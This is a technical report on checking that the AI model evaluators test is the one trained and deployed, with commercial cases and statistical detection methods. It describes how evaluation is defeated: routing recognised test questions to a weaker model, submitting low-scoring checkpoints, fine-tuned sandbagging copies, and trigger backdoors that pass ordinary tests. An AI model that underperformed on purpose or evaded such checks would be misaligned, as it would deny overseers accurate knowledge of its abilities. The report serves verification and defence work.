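# Verifying that the AI model submitted for evaluation is the model that was trained and deployed

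## The substitution problem and what counts as the same model

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator that did not build the model depends on the builder to present the right one. Here, model verification means checking that the model under test is the one the builder trained and deployed. The problem arises between companies and their customers and between companies and regulators, and it is hardest between states that have signed an agreement about AI but do not trust each other.

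Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use a language model that can plan a cyberattack without human help, and that each may test the other's models. One state has a large model and a small one from the same family, and it gives the inspectors the small one. The inspectors test it properly and accurately record that it fails to plan an attack. The state's own agencies go on using the large model, which the inspectors haven't tested.

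In this example, the state that presents the model is the tested party, the state that wants proof is the verifier, and substitution means presenting or serving a model other than the one claimed. Under a treaty, each state would normally play both roles, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the problem the "authenticity" of evaluations and focuses on states throughout. Most of the measurements, however, come from commercial settings, where companies sell access to a named model over the internet. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual motives for substitution there: a smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and a busy provider may reroute requests to whatever has spare capacity.

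A company that cheats its customers serves a weaker model than it advertised, while a state that cheats its inspectors submits a weaker model than the one it uses. The state also has far more money and skill to hide the substitution. A detection rate measured on a company saving on hardware is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how often the same test would catch a government.

### Weights, tokens and scaffolds

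A language model consists mostly of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model examples and repeatedly adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls them weights and describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. A "70B" model has about 70 billion weights. The weights and the code that runs them determine the model's output.

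Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. After the main phase of training, they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data to suit it to a task or make it safer. Fine-tuning changes the weights too. One training run can therefore produce many related models, some much weaker than others.

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws at random, so the same question can get different answers. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the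 model assigned to it, so a token with probability one half has a log probability of about −0.69. Some services return log probabilities along with the text, and a verifier can learn more from them than from the text alone.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. A 70B model fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 70 at 8 bits. Cai and colleagues note that the smaller copy often runs faster and keeps much of the original's ability, but its output probabilities shift slightly.

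A scaffold is the software around the model, including the prompts, the tools the model may call, and the program that decides when to call the model again. Changing the scaffold and changing the weights have different effects. *SIA* (2026) studies AI agents that improve themselves by changing both. In one task, removing noise from biological count data, the first weight update led the model to round its estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, a step that no scaffold edit had introduced. Scaffold changes matter as much to a verifier, since a good scaffold can enable a model to do work it would not do alone.

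### The three links

A test result is relevant to the agreement only if the verifier can link the model it was given to that model's origin, to the answers that were scored, and to the model the tested party uses afterwards.

The training link connects the declared training run to the submitted model. It is meant to stop the tested party from submitting an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model acquired the ability in question. This is the easiest substitution because the file already exists and came from the declared run. The link should also rule out a smaller model trained separately and a copy fine-tuned to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

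The scoring link connects the submitted model to the outputs that the inspectors scored. Inspectors often do not run the model themselves. They send prompts and get text back, and that text may come from a compressed copy or from a small model that answers only the dangerous questions. Cai and colleagues describe a commercial provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions, answers those with the genuine model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. A state would only need to do the reverse, sending the test questions it recognises to the weaker model and everything else to the genuine one.

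The deployment link connects the submitted model to the model in use. After the inspection, the tested party can use a larger model, a copy fine-tuned to be more capable, or the same weights in a stronger scaffold. The model in use can also differ from the submitted one without any cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that commercial providers change weights, prompts, filters and serving software under an unchanged name, so an auditor who tested a model before release cannot tell from the name whether the public has the same one.

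They also collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings, and recorded the identifier that OpenAI attaches to each response for the configuration that produced it. The name with the fewest different identifiers returned 37, although it included a date and was supposed to be a fixed version. The name with the most returned 223. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier covers, so these counts show that something in the serving set-up kept changing, but not that the weights did.

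Some agreements don't need all three links. A limit on how fast a state's models may improve needs the training link and the scoring link. A rule about what government agencies may use needs the scoring link and the deployment link, and might not cover training history. In the opening example, the deployment link failed.

All three links start from something the tested party has declared. If the state in the example runs its large model in a data centre it never mentioned, every link can hold for the small model while the inspectors learn nothing about the large one. Hashes, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can help show that a model is the one declared, but not that it is the best the tested party has. Harack and colleagues judge that states have no reliable view of one another's computing. Scher and Thiergart would use intelligence work to address this gap, reasoning that a far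 stronger model in wide economic or military use might be noticed. They concede that two of the most important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be hard to spot.

### What "same" can mean

In the strictest sense, two copies of a model are the same if every bit of their weights matches. A verifier can check this without reading the weights by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from the files. This check is useful for finding out whether anyone altered the files between two moments, and it requires no judgement from the inspector.

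Comparing hashes is also both too strict and too lax, depending on what the check covers. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set up small open models as complete systems and recorded a hash for each listed component (model, system prompt, tools, document search, supporting software and output processing). When they reworded the system prompt without altering its meaning, the check failed although every decision stayed the same. When they raised the temperature, which was not on the list, from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed but the check passed. It also passed when they inserted an instruction into the template that formats each conversation, which changed 77.5% of outputs. These figures come from one 7B model and 120 mostly simple tasks per condition, though the same pattern appeared with the other models they tried.

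Identical weights also do not guarantee identical scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an official score of 34.89 on *BIG-Bench Hard*, a public set of reasoning problems. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports 34.98 for the same model with a widely used testing program and 35.01 with the project's own evaluator, in a run on files whose hashes matched the published ones. Different testing software may entirely explain these small gaps, but a verifier that required equal scores would accuse an honest party.

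A looser sense asks for identical outputs. Because inference usually involves random draws, this has to mean identical probabilities of outputs, and Cai and colleagues define it so. Write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the probability that the claimed model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for the same probability in the service under examination. The provider is honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

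for all prompts $x$ drawn from the set that the auditor samples, and a substitution has occurred if the two differ for some of them. This sense suits a verifier that can put questions to the model but cannot see its files, provided that it has a reference model, meaning a trusted copy of the claimed model to compare against. By this definition a quantized copy counts as a substitute, since its probabilities shift, however little.

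Comparing outputs can miss a substituted model if the test prompts don't reveal the difference. Su and colleagues planted an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On the ordinary tests, the altered system made exactly the same decisions as the clean one, but on 58 prompts that contained the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. They also prove a limit on what such tests can detect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance, from 0 to 1, between the two systems' output probabilities on the test prompts. With $N$ queries, the probability that a test flags the altered system can exceed the probability that it flags the clean one by at most $N\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a hundred queries give a difference of at most ten percentage points, and if $\varepsilon$ is zero, no number of queries helps. Su and colleagues altered the system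 prompt, but the limit holds for any change that leaves the tested outputs the same, including fine-tuning.

For an agreement that caps a dangerous ability, the useful definition of "same model" may be "close enough in capability". Under that definition, a quantized copy that plans attacks as badly as the original is the same model, but a fine-tuned copy that plans them well is not, even if it started from the same checkpoint. Easy tests do not separate such models, so applying this definition requires harder ones. When Su and colleagues replaced a 14B model with a 7B one, the substitute was fully accepted under standard scoring. In another pair, the substitute scored 100% and the declared model 92.8%. When they replaced a 7B model with a 1.5B one, acceptance fell to 85.6% under standard scoring and 38.3% under strict scoring.

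Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise in which the tested party uses a secure record of every change to show that one model derives from another with only a few changes. The parties could then agree on a limit to how much a model may change between testing and release. But a small edit can have large effects, as the trigger experiment shows, so the limit would still need to be backed by new tests.

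Someone also has to specify which changes are allowed. *CertClaim* (2026), which deals with commercial coding services, allows an honest service to change the sampling settings, system prompt and numerical precision, among other things. The substitutes it forbids include models from other families, further-trained copies, quantized copies, and merges, which blend the claimed model's weights with those of another. Changes in precision are therefore allowed and quantization is not, although both concern how many bits represent a number. A company can set such rules in its terms of service, but two rival states would have to negotiate them. If they required identical files, every routine update would need a new evaluation.

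### Authenticity, security and trust

Scher and Thiergart set several conditions for evaluations between states, and model identity is only one of them. The verifier must be confident that it is testing the model of interest, which may be a deployed model or the product of a declared training run. Both sides must be able to protect their secrets, chiefly the weights on one side and the test questions on the other. The tests must also measure what they are meant to measure.

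It is hard to verify a model's identity while keeping both its weights and the test questions secret. The simplest proof of identity is for the developer to hand over the weights, but it will refuse because anyone with the weights has the model. If the verifier hands over its questions, the developer can prepare for them. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the ideal evaluation as double-blind, meaning that the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot learn exactly which evaluations are run. Scher and Thiergart regard identity and secrecy as fairly narrow engineering problems, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. They see effective testing as a long scientific effort. Even if the verifier has the right model, the results can be wrong if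 the model or its developer deliberately holds back.

The methods they favour would work even if the tested party were dishonest, as long as it took part. Practice in 2024 fell far short of this. They wrote that external evaluations "rely almost entirely on trust" that developers are not acting adversarially. Developers also often altered a model between outside testing and release.

The remark probably still holds, though the evidence for 2026 is indirect. In July 2026 Singapore AISI reported wide agreement that secure infrastructure for outside testing is possible, but also reported that existing infrastructure falls short of what is possible. In May, Ristea and Mavroudis found that the key management needed for sealed hardware at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI systems. Neither work surveys individual external evaluations, so some may already do better. Those would still be of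 little help to an agreement between rivals, because such tests developed among parties that mostly expected good faith.

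## Recorded cases where the tested model and the served model differed

Several times between 2024 and 2026, companies published a score for one model and released a different one to the public. In most of these cases, the company tested a stronger model than it released, which is the reverse of the treaty example. But the substitution works the same way in both directions and is about as hard to notice.

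### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by showing visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, while a different version of Maverick held second place on the site. The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

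The mismatch came out because several testers found that Maverick did worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena's setting that adjusts for length and formatting moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. The thirty-place gap may also be smaller than it sounds, since The Decoder notes that the scores of different models are often very close.

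LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies.

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced, credited the LMArena score of 1417 to an experimental chat version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name ended in "Experimental". But Meta did not point out that the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

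Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and attributed the uneven quality that users saw to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving Meta to found his own company and may have had reasons to be harsh. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, which concerned training data, and it suggests that Meta chose the variants deliberately. The case is best described as a disclosed substitution that still misled people.

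Meta also had many variants to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's comparison records, counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main one. The site let providers test several private models at once without releasing any of them. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the models' true level. A developer can therefore gain by publishing only its best result, and a state with 27 checkpoints could submit whichever scored lowest on a dangerous task.

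### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a start-up called OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that it performed worse than Llama 3.1 70B.

Shumer replied that the uploaded weights were a mixture of several models and that the version his team hosted was better. He gave selected people private access to that version. Artificial Analysis tested it and got better results but could not confirm which model it had reached, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer's team then uploaded new weights, which did significantly worse than the private service. Some users reported signs that the service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude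 3.5 Sonnet.

About a month after the launch Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and hosted the service, published a post-mortem. He wrote that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some of the scores. VentureBeat (2024) gives both sets:

| Test | What it covers | Claimed in September | Corrected in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 89.9% | 90.94% |
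| GPQA | graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | writing code | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

It is fairly well established that the first public weights were not the model behind the announced scores, as Shumer himself said, and that four of the six scores fell after the correction. The team was at least careless, since Chaudhary admitted that it had not checked whether people could download and run the model.

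Nobody has publicly established whether the private service relayed Claude's answers. Chaudhary confirmed that some of the odd outputs, including references to Claude, were reproducible, but denied that the service had used Claude. He released weights, training data and code so that others could check. Sceptics replied that a month was long enough to fine-tune a new model to produce the same odd outputs. This objection is hard to answer because no one had recorded in September which files the service was running. A verifier who tests a model through the tested party's own service without keeping such a record would be in the same position as Artificial Analysis.

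### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, to test a preview of its reasoning model o3. The preview scored 76% on a partly private puzzle set with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

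The medium run returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation counted the missing seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been at most 60%. At the high setting, the model answered too few puzzles for a fair score, so there is no like-for-like comparison with the 88%.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview that had been tested. It had fine-tuned the released model for chat and product use, added the ability to process images, and offered users less computing per question than the preview had used. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public puzzle data but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize published all of this within a week of the release. OpenAI was open about the substitution, but for four months the only public scores under the name o3 had come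 from a model that was not for sale.

OpenAI's o3 also received two different scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 solved over 25% of them. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the set, tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that both the model and the problem set had changed between the two tests. Dataconomy (2025) adds that o3 used a great deal of computing to reach 25%, and that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The model, the computing and the problems may each have contributed to the gap, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

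### Which checkpoint the evaluators had

Scores can also differ between two checkpoints of one model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network attack. One checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in the results from April 2026, and the other completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

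Ten attempts is a small sample, so the doubling is suggestive but not conclusive. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time. But if an agreement forbade any model that completes this attack in at least half of its attempts, the first checkpoint would pass on these results and the second would fail, although both carry the same name.

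A developer's safety report, often called a system card, should identify the checkpoint that evaluators tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that these reports seldom do so precisely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of model families. Customers can call a fixed version dated 7 August 2025, but the card does not identify the dated version that produced the scores. Google, Meta and xAI also use family names in their reports.

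Anthropic came closest to naming the evaluated model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, but some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it means readers cannot assume that each figure describes the model customers use.

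### One open model at several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can download them and sell access to what they all advertise as the same model. Epoch AI ran one test on the open model GLM-4.6 at different hosting companies, and the scores ranged from about 80% to under 40%. That spread is wider than the 35-point drop between the o3 preview and the released o3 at its low setting.

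The score does not identify the cause. A host may have compressed the weights, limited the length of the text the model can handle, or made a mistake in its software. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) use logs from a service that measures hosts to argue that customers buy one provider's version of a model rather than the model alone. Each version has its own text limits, speed and reliability, all of which can change over time.

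Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Together AI served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at a precision it did not state. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have, so the two services can respond differently to the same prompt.

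Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that compression creates the same problem for developers' own products. He says developers evaluate a model at full precision, then ship a quantized copy and rarely repeat the tests. This is an opinion piece, but the practice he describes would make the deployed model differ from the tested one even if no one meant to deceive.

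Developers can also miss changes in their own service, even when they have the weights, the code and the servers. In September 2025 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude to three separate bugs that had appeared close together and made its answers worse. Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not detected the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had occurred.

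### Whether public documents connect the two models

Some of these mismatches would be easier to find if providers published which model they had evaluated and which one they were serving. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), checked whether the public documents of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosting companies) linked a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. None did so completely. The documents did not consistently name the exact version evaluated, let users see which version was answering them, or explain which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

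The same study included four small probes of live services. One examined answers that redirect a user to something safer without refusing. Another compared DeepSeek V3, an open model, across endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. A third compared languages within a single service, and the last repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the probes are not evidence that anyone swapped a model. No public record ties each service to an evaluated version, so an outsider cannot tell whether the weights, a filter or the hosting caused the variation.

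Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts, using 29 questions about what each discloses. All nine developers offered dated or numbered versions of their models, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving the model behind it through ten releases. It recorded the changes in its public release notes, but a customer who kept using the name would have received different models over time.

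None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety report. A response may include a version name, but the provider supplies that name itself. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing does not explain this gap. Technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain it either, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash of its contents.

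Outsiders who try to check can run into legal trouble. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language that could cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure in the audit, explicitly bans benchmarking.

One of the two researchers did the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported it. This audit and the ICML study also cover only what companies tell the public. A government evaluator working with a developer may receive more information in private, but it would still come from the developer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which examined the commitments of five providers and Together AI, concludes that auditors' findings can go out of date without the auditors being able to tell, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it.

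### No recorded case involving a state

There is no documented case of a state deceiving an evaluator about which model was being tested. This is weak evidence that states would behave honestly, because a successful deception would leave no public trace. States have also had little opportunity to deceive, since no known agreement gives a state the right to test a rival's models.

The commercial cases became known because outsiders could access the released model or because the company disclosed the difference. LMArena could rank the released Maverick because Meta had published its weights, and ARC Prize could test the released o3 because OpenAI sold access to it. An inspector would not have such access to a model that a state keeps inside its own agencies. The commercial record probably also misses cases where the public never had a second model to compare.

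The recorded cases show that mismatches are common and that many involve no intent to deceive. Inspectors therefore could not treat a mismatch as proof of cheating, and a state that was cheating could blame a newer checkpoint, a compressed copy or a software fault, each of which has caused innocent mismatches before.

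## Comparing the behaviour of two models, and how comparison is defeated

A verifier who can only send prompts and read answers can still look for a substituted model by comparing its answers with those of a reference model. Researchers have developed nearly all such comparisons for customers of commercial services, who have the same limited access. Most of the methods assume an open model, which the customer can run as a reference. Inspectors from a rival state would rarely have a reference copy, so the detection rates in this research are closer to an upper limit on what they could achieve than to a forecast.

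### Testing whether one model could have written both sets of answers

Copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently, so the verifier compares distributions, meaning how often each model gives each answer. She samples answers from both models and calculates the probability of a difference at least this large if all the answers came from the same model. If that probability is below, say, 5%, she concludes that the models differ.

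At a 5% threshold, one honest service in twenty will fail the test by chance, so the false-alarm rate is also 5%. The detection rate, or power, is the share of substitutions that the test catches. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other. An inspectorate that tested an honest state once a month at a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

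Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between two samples with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel $k(y,y')$, a rule that scores how similar two answers are. For a single prompt, with $P$ the reference model's distribution of answers and $Q$ the service's, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

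Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two answers from the same model. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from one model and an answer from the other. If the models are the same, these average similarities are equal and the result is zero. The verifier averages the result over the prompts if there are several.

The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the prompt asks for a fruit in two words, and each word is one token. The reference model answers "red apple", "red apple" and "red pear". The service answers "green apple", "green pear" and "green pear". The three pairs of reference answers share 2, 1 and 1 words, an average of 4/3. The three pairs of service answers also share 4/3 words on average. The nine pairs that match a reference answer with a service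 answer share four words in total, an average of 4/9. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 4/9, or about 1.78.

To find out whether 1.78 is large, the verifier can use a permutation test. She pools the six answers, splits them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and recalculates the MMD each time. If one model wrote all six, the real grouping should not stand out. The real grouping, which separates red from green, scores 1.78, and so does the grouping that separates apples from pears. The other eight score −0.44 (the true MMD can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can). Two of the ten groupings, including the real one, score at least 1.78, so the probability of a score that high under a single model is 0.2, well above the 5% threshold.

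Three answers from each model could not have been enough to show a difference, because even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten. Four from each allow 35 groupings, which lowers that probability to about 3%. Real tests use hundreds of answers and a random selection of the possible groupings.

The choice of kernel also limits what the test can detect. A kernel that only counts identical answers would reveal any difference with enough samples, but long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample would probably contain no matches. A kernel that counts matching positions works with small samples but misses some differences. For example, if one model says "red apple" half the time and "green pear" half the time, and another says "red pear" half the time and "green apple" half the time, the MMD between them would be zero, because both models use each word equally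 often in each position.

### How well the test works when the reference model is available

Gao and colleagues gave open models 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per extract, or 250 from each model, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations were quantization and watermarking; watermarking slightly biases a model's word choice so that software can recognise its text. The test was much less likely to catch an altered copy that stored its weights at 16 bits instead of 32.

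The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code for 42 steps at a low learning rate, then tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. The test still detected the change more than half the time, so fine-tuning on one subject had affected the model's answers on another.

The test also distinguished 13 different models from one another every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It told the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 apart only 75% of the time. In general, models from the same family produced more similar text than models of the same size. This is a problem for an inspector, because the substitute in the treaty example is a smaller model from the same family.

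In the summer of 2024, the group tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than one dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had matched the published weights, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two such results. Some of the eleven were further from the reference than a different model would have been. The test does not show whether the cause was compression, a software fault or deliberate substitution.

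### Methods that need only text

The easiest check is to ask the model its name. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note that the answer does not distinguish between sizes, versions or quantized copies of a model. A hidden system prompt can also change the name a model gives. For example, the references to Claude in Reflection 70B's answers did not establish which model the service was running.

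A verifier can instead train a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to identify which model wrote a text. Zhu and colleagues judge that the classifier method they reviewed needs far too many queries to be practical, and that fingerprinting methods, which recognise a model by patterns in its text, fail to detect quantized copies. Cai and colleagues also conclude that statistical tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

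A classifier can also perform worse in use than its published score suggests. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several classifiers trained on short texts from small open models. On general questions, a classifier based on the language model BERT had an AUC of 0.94. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 54% of substitutions on average and 9% for the hardest pair of models. An inspectorate would need a low false-alarm rate, since each alarm would be an accusation against a government.

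LLMmap instead sends a few specially written questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In an independent test reported in *CertClaim*, LLMmap had an AUC of 0.877 when the substitute came from another family, but 0.497 when it was another model from the same developer. It also flagged 14.6% of honest services that ran the claimed model in its default settings. Zhu and colleagues point out that fingerprints of this kind serve to establish a model's origin, so their designers want them to survive fine-tuning. An inspector looking for a fine-tuned copy needs a fingerprint that fine-tuning changes.

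### Methods that need the reference model's probabilities

In Zhu and colleagues' rank test, the verifier sends each question to the service only once and uses the reference model's internal numbers to get more information from each answer. The verifier has the reference model answer the same question many times, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and ranks the service's answer among them.

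She first gives each answer a score. At each position, the reference model orders all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the verifier notes where the token actually used stands in that order. If an answer's three tokens stand first, first and fourth, their natural logarithms are 0, 0 and 1.39, and the average, 0.46, is the score. A higher score means that the answer is more surprising to the reference model. For question $i$, the verifier counts how many of the $m$ reference answers score lower than the service's answer, which gives $a_i$, and how many score exactly the same, which gives $b_i$. The service's rank is

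$$r_i=\frac{a_i+u_i\,b_i}{m},$$

where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 reference answers and equals none, its rank is 0.37.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answers are ordinary members of the reference group, so the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the reference model finds less likely, and its ranks bunch towards 1. To measure the bunching, the verifier puts the $n$ ranks in order and compares the $k$-th smallest, $r_{(k)}$, with its value in a perfectly even spread, which is $(k-\tfrac12)/n$. She adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

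$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-\tfrac12}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

Four evenly spread ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.02, while bunched ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The bunched ranks would fail the test, because the statistic exceeds roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time when the two models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, the rank test had a higher detection rate than MMD for quantized copies, fine-tuned copies, hidden system prompts that weakened the model's safety training, and entirely different models. On live commercial services, the two tests mostly gave the same result.

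Some differences still take many questions to detect. *CertClaim* applied a version of the rank test to a 6-bit copy of Devstral, an open coding model, and detected the copy 8.3% of the time with 400 questions and 91.7% of the time with 1,600. The test missed blends of Devstral with a small share of its predecessor's weights more than nine times in ten, however many questions it used.

The MMD and rank tests both evaluate answers as a group. As *DiFR* notes, they check whether the answers are consistent with the reference model's distribution, without using the random numbers behind each draw. A verifier who knew those numbers could check an individual answer, and some methods that re-compute outputs rely on this.

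### How far log probabilities can be relied on

If a service returns log probabilities, the verifier can run the same text through the reference model and compare the values token by token. This can expose a quantized copy even when it outputs the same words.

Cai and colleagues revised their view of this method after the first version of their paper. In the later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they conclude that ordinary variation in commercial services defeats the method, and they describe software-only methods in general as "fundamentally unreliable". It is safer for an inspector to plan around the later view.

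*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports that accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% between runs, even at settings that should have removed randomness. It suggests that this may be partly because services process several users' requests together.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its method repeatedly requests a single output token and compares each token's average log probability over time. Individual values vary, but the averages are steady enough to reveal small changes, and the test is cheap enough to repeat regularly.

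These findings are compatible if the verifier is asking a different question in each case. Averaging reduces random variation. If single readings vary by about 0.05 and a change in the model shifts them by 0.01, one reading cannot reveal the shift, but the average of 400 readings has an error of about 0.0025, which is small enough to reveal it. However, an innocent change, such as a move to different chips, could also cause a steady shift of 0.01, and averaging would reveal that just as clearly. The method is therefore good at showing that a service has changed, but less able to show that the weights have changed or that a service on unfamiliar hardware runs the claimed model.

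### Choosing the questions

The choice of inputs can matter more than the statistics. *Trust from afar*, an ICML 2026 paper, treats verification as a challenge and response, in which the verifier sends chosen inputs and compares the replies with those of a trusted reference model. Its experiments measured how many queries it took to detect fine-tuned, compressed and sabotaged variants of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

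Detection depended more on the type of question than on the type of alteration. One dishonest service could pass a test of repeated tokens by switching between models, but a single challenge that mixed several kinds of input exposed it. Another variant contained a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. It passed every ordinary set of questions, but one query exposed it when the verifier's questions took the trigger into account.

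That last result assumes that the verifier has some idea what the trigger might be. In Su and colleagues' trigger experiment, described earlier, the ordinary tests showed no difference. The GPT-2 results therefore support using varied questions, but they don't show how many queries an inspector would need for a modern model whose owner chose the trigger.

### Planting a signal with the tested party's help

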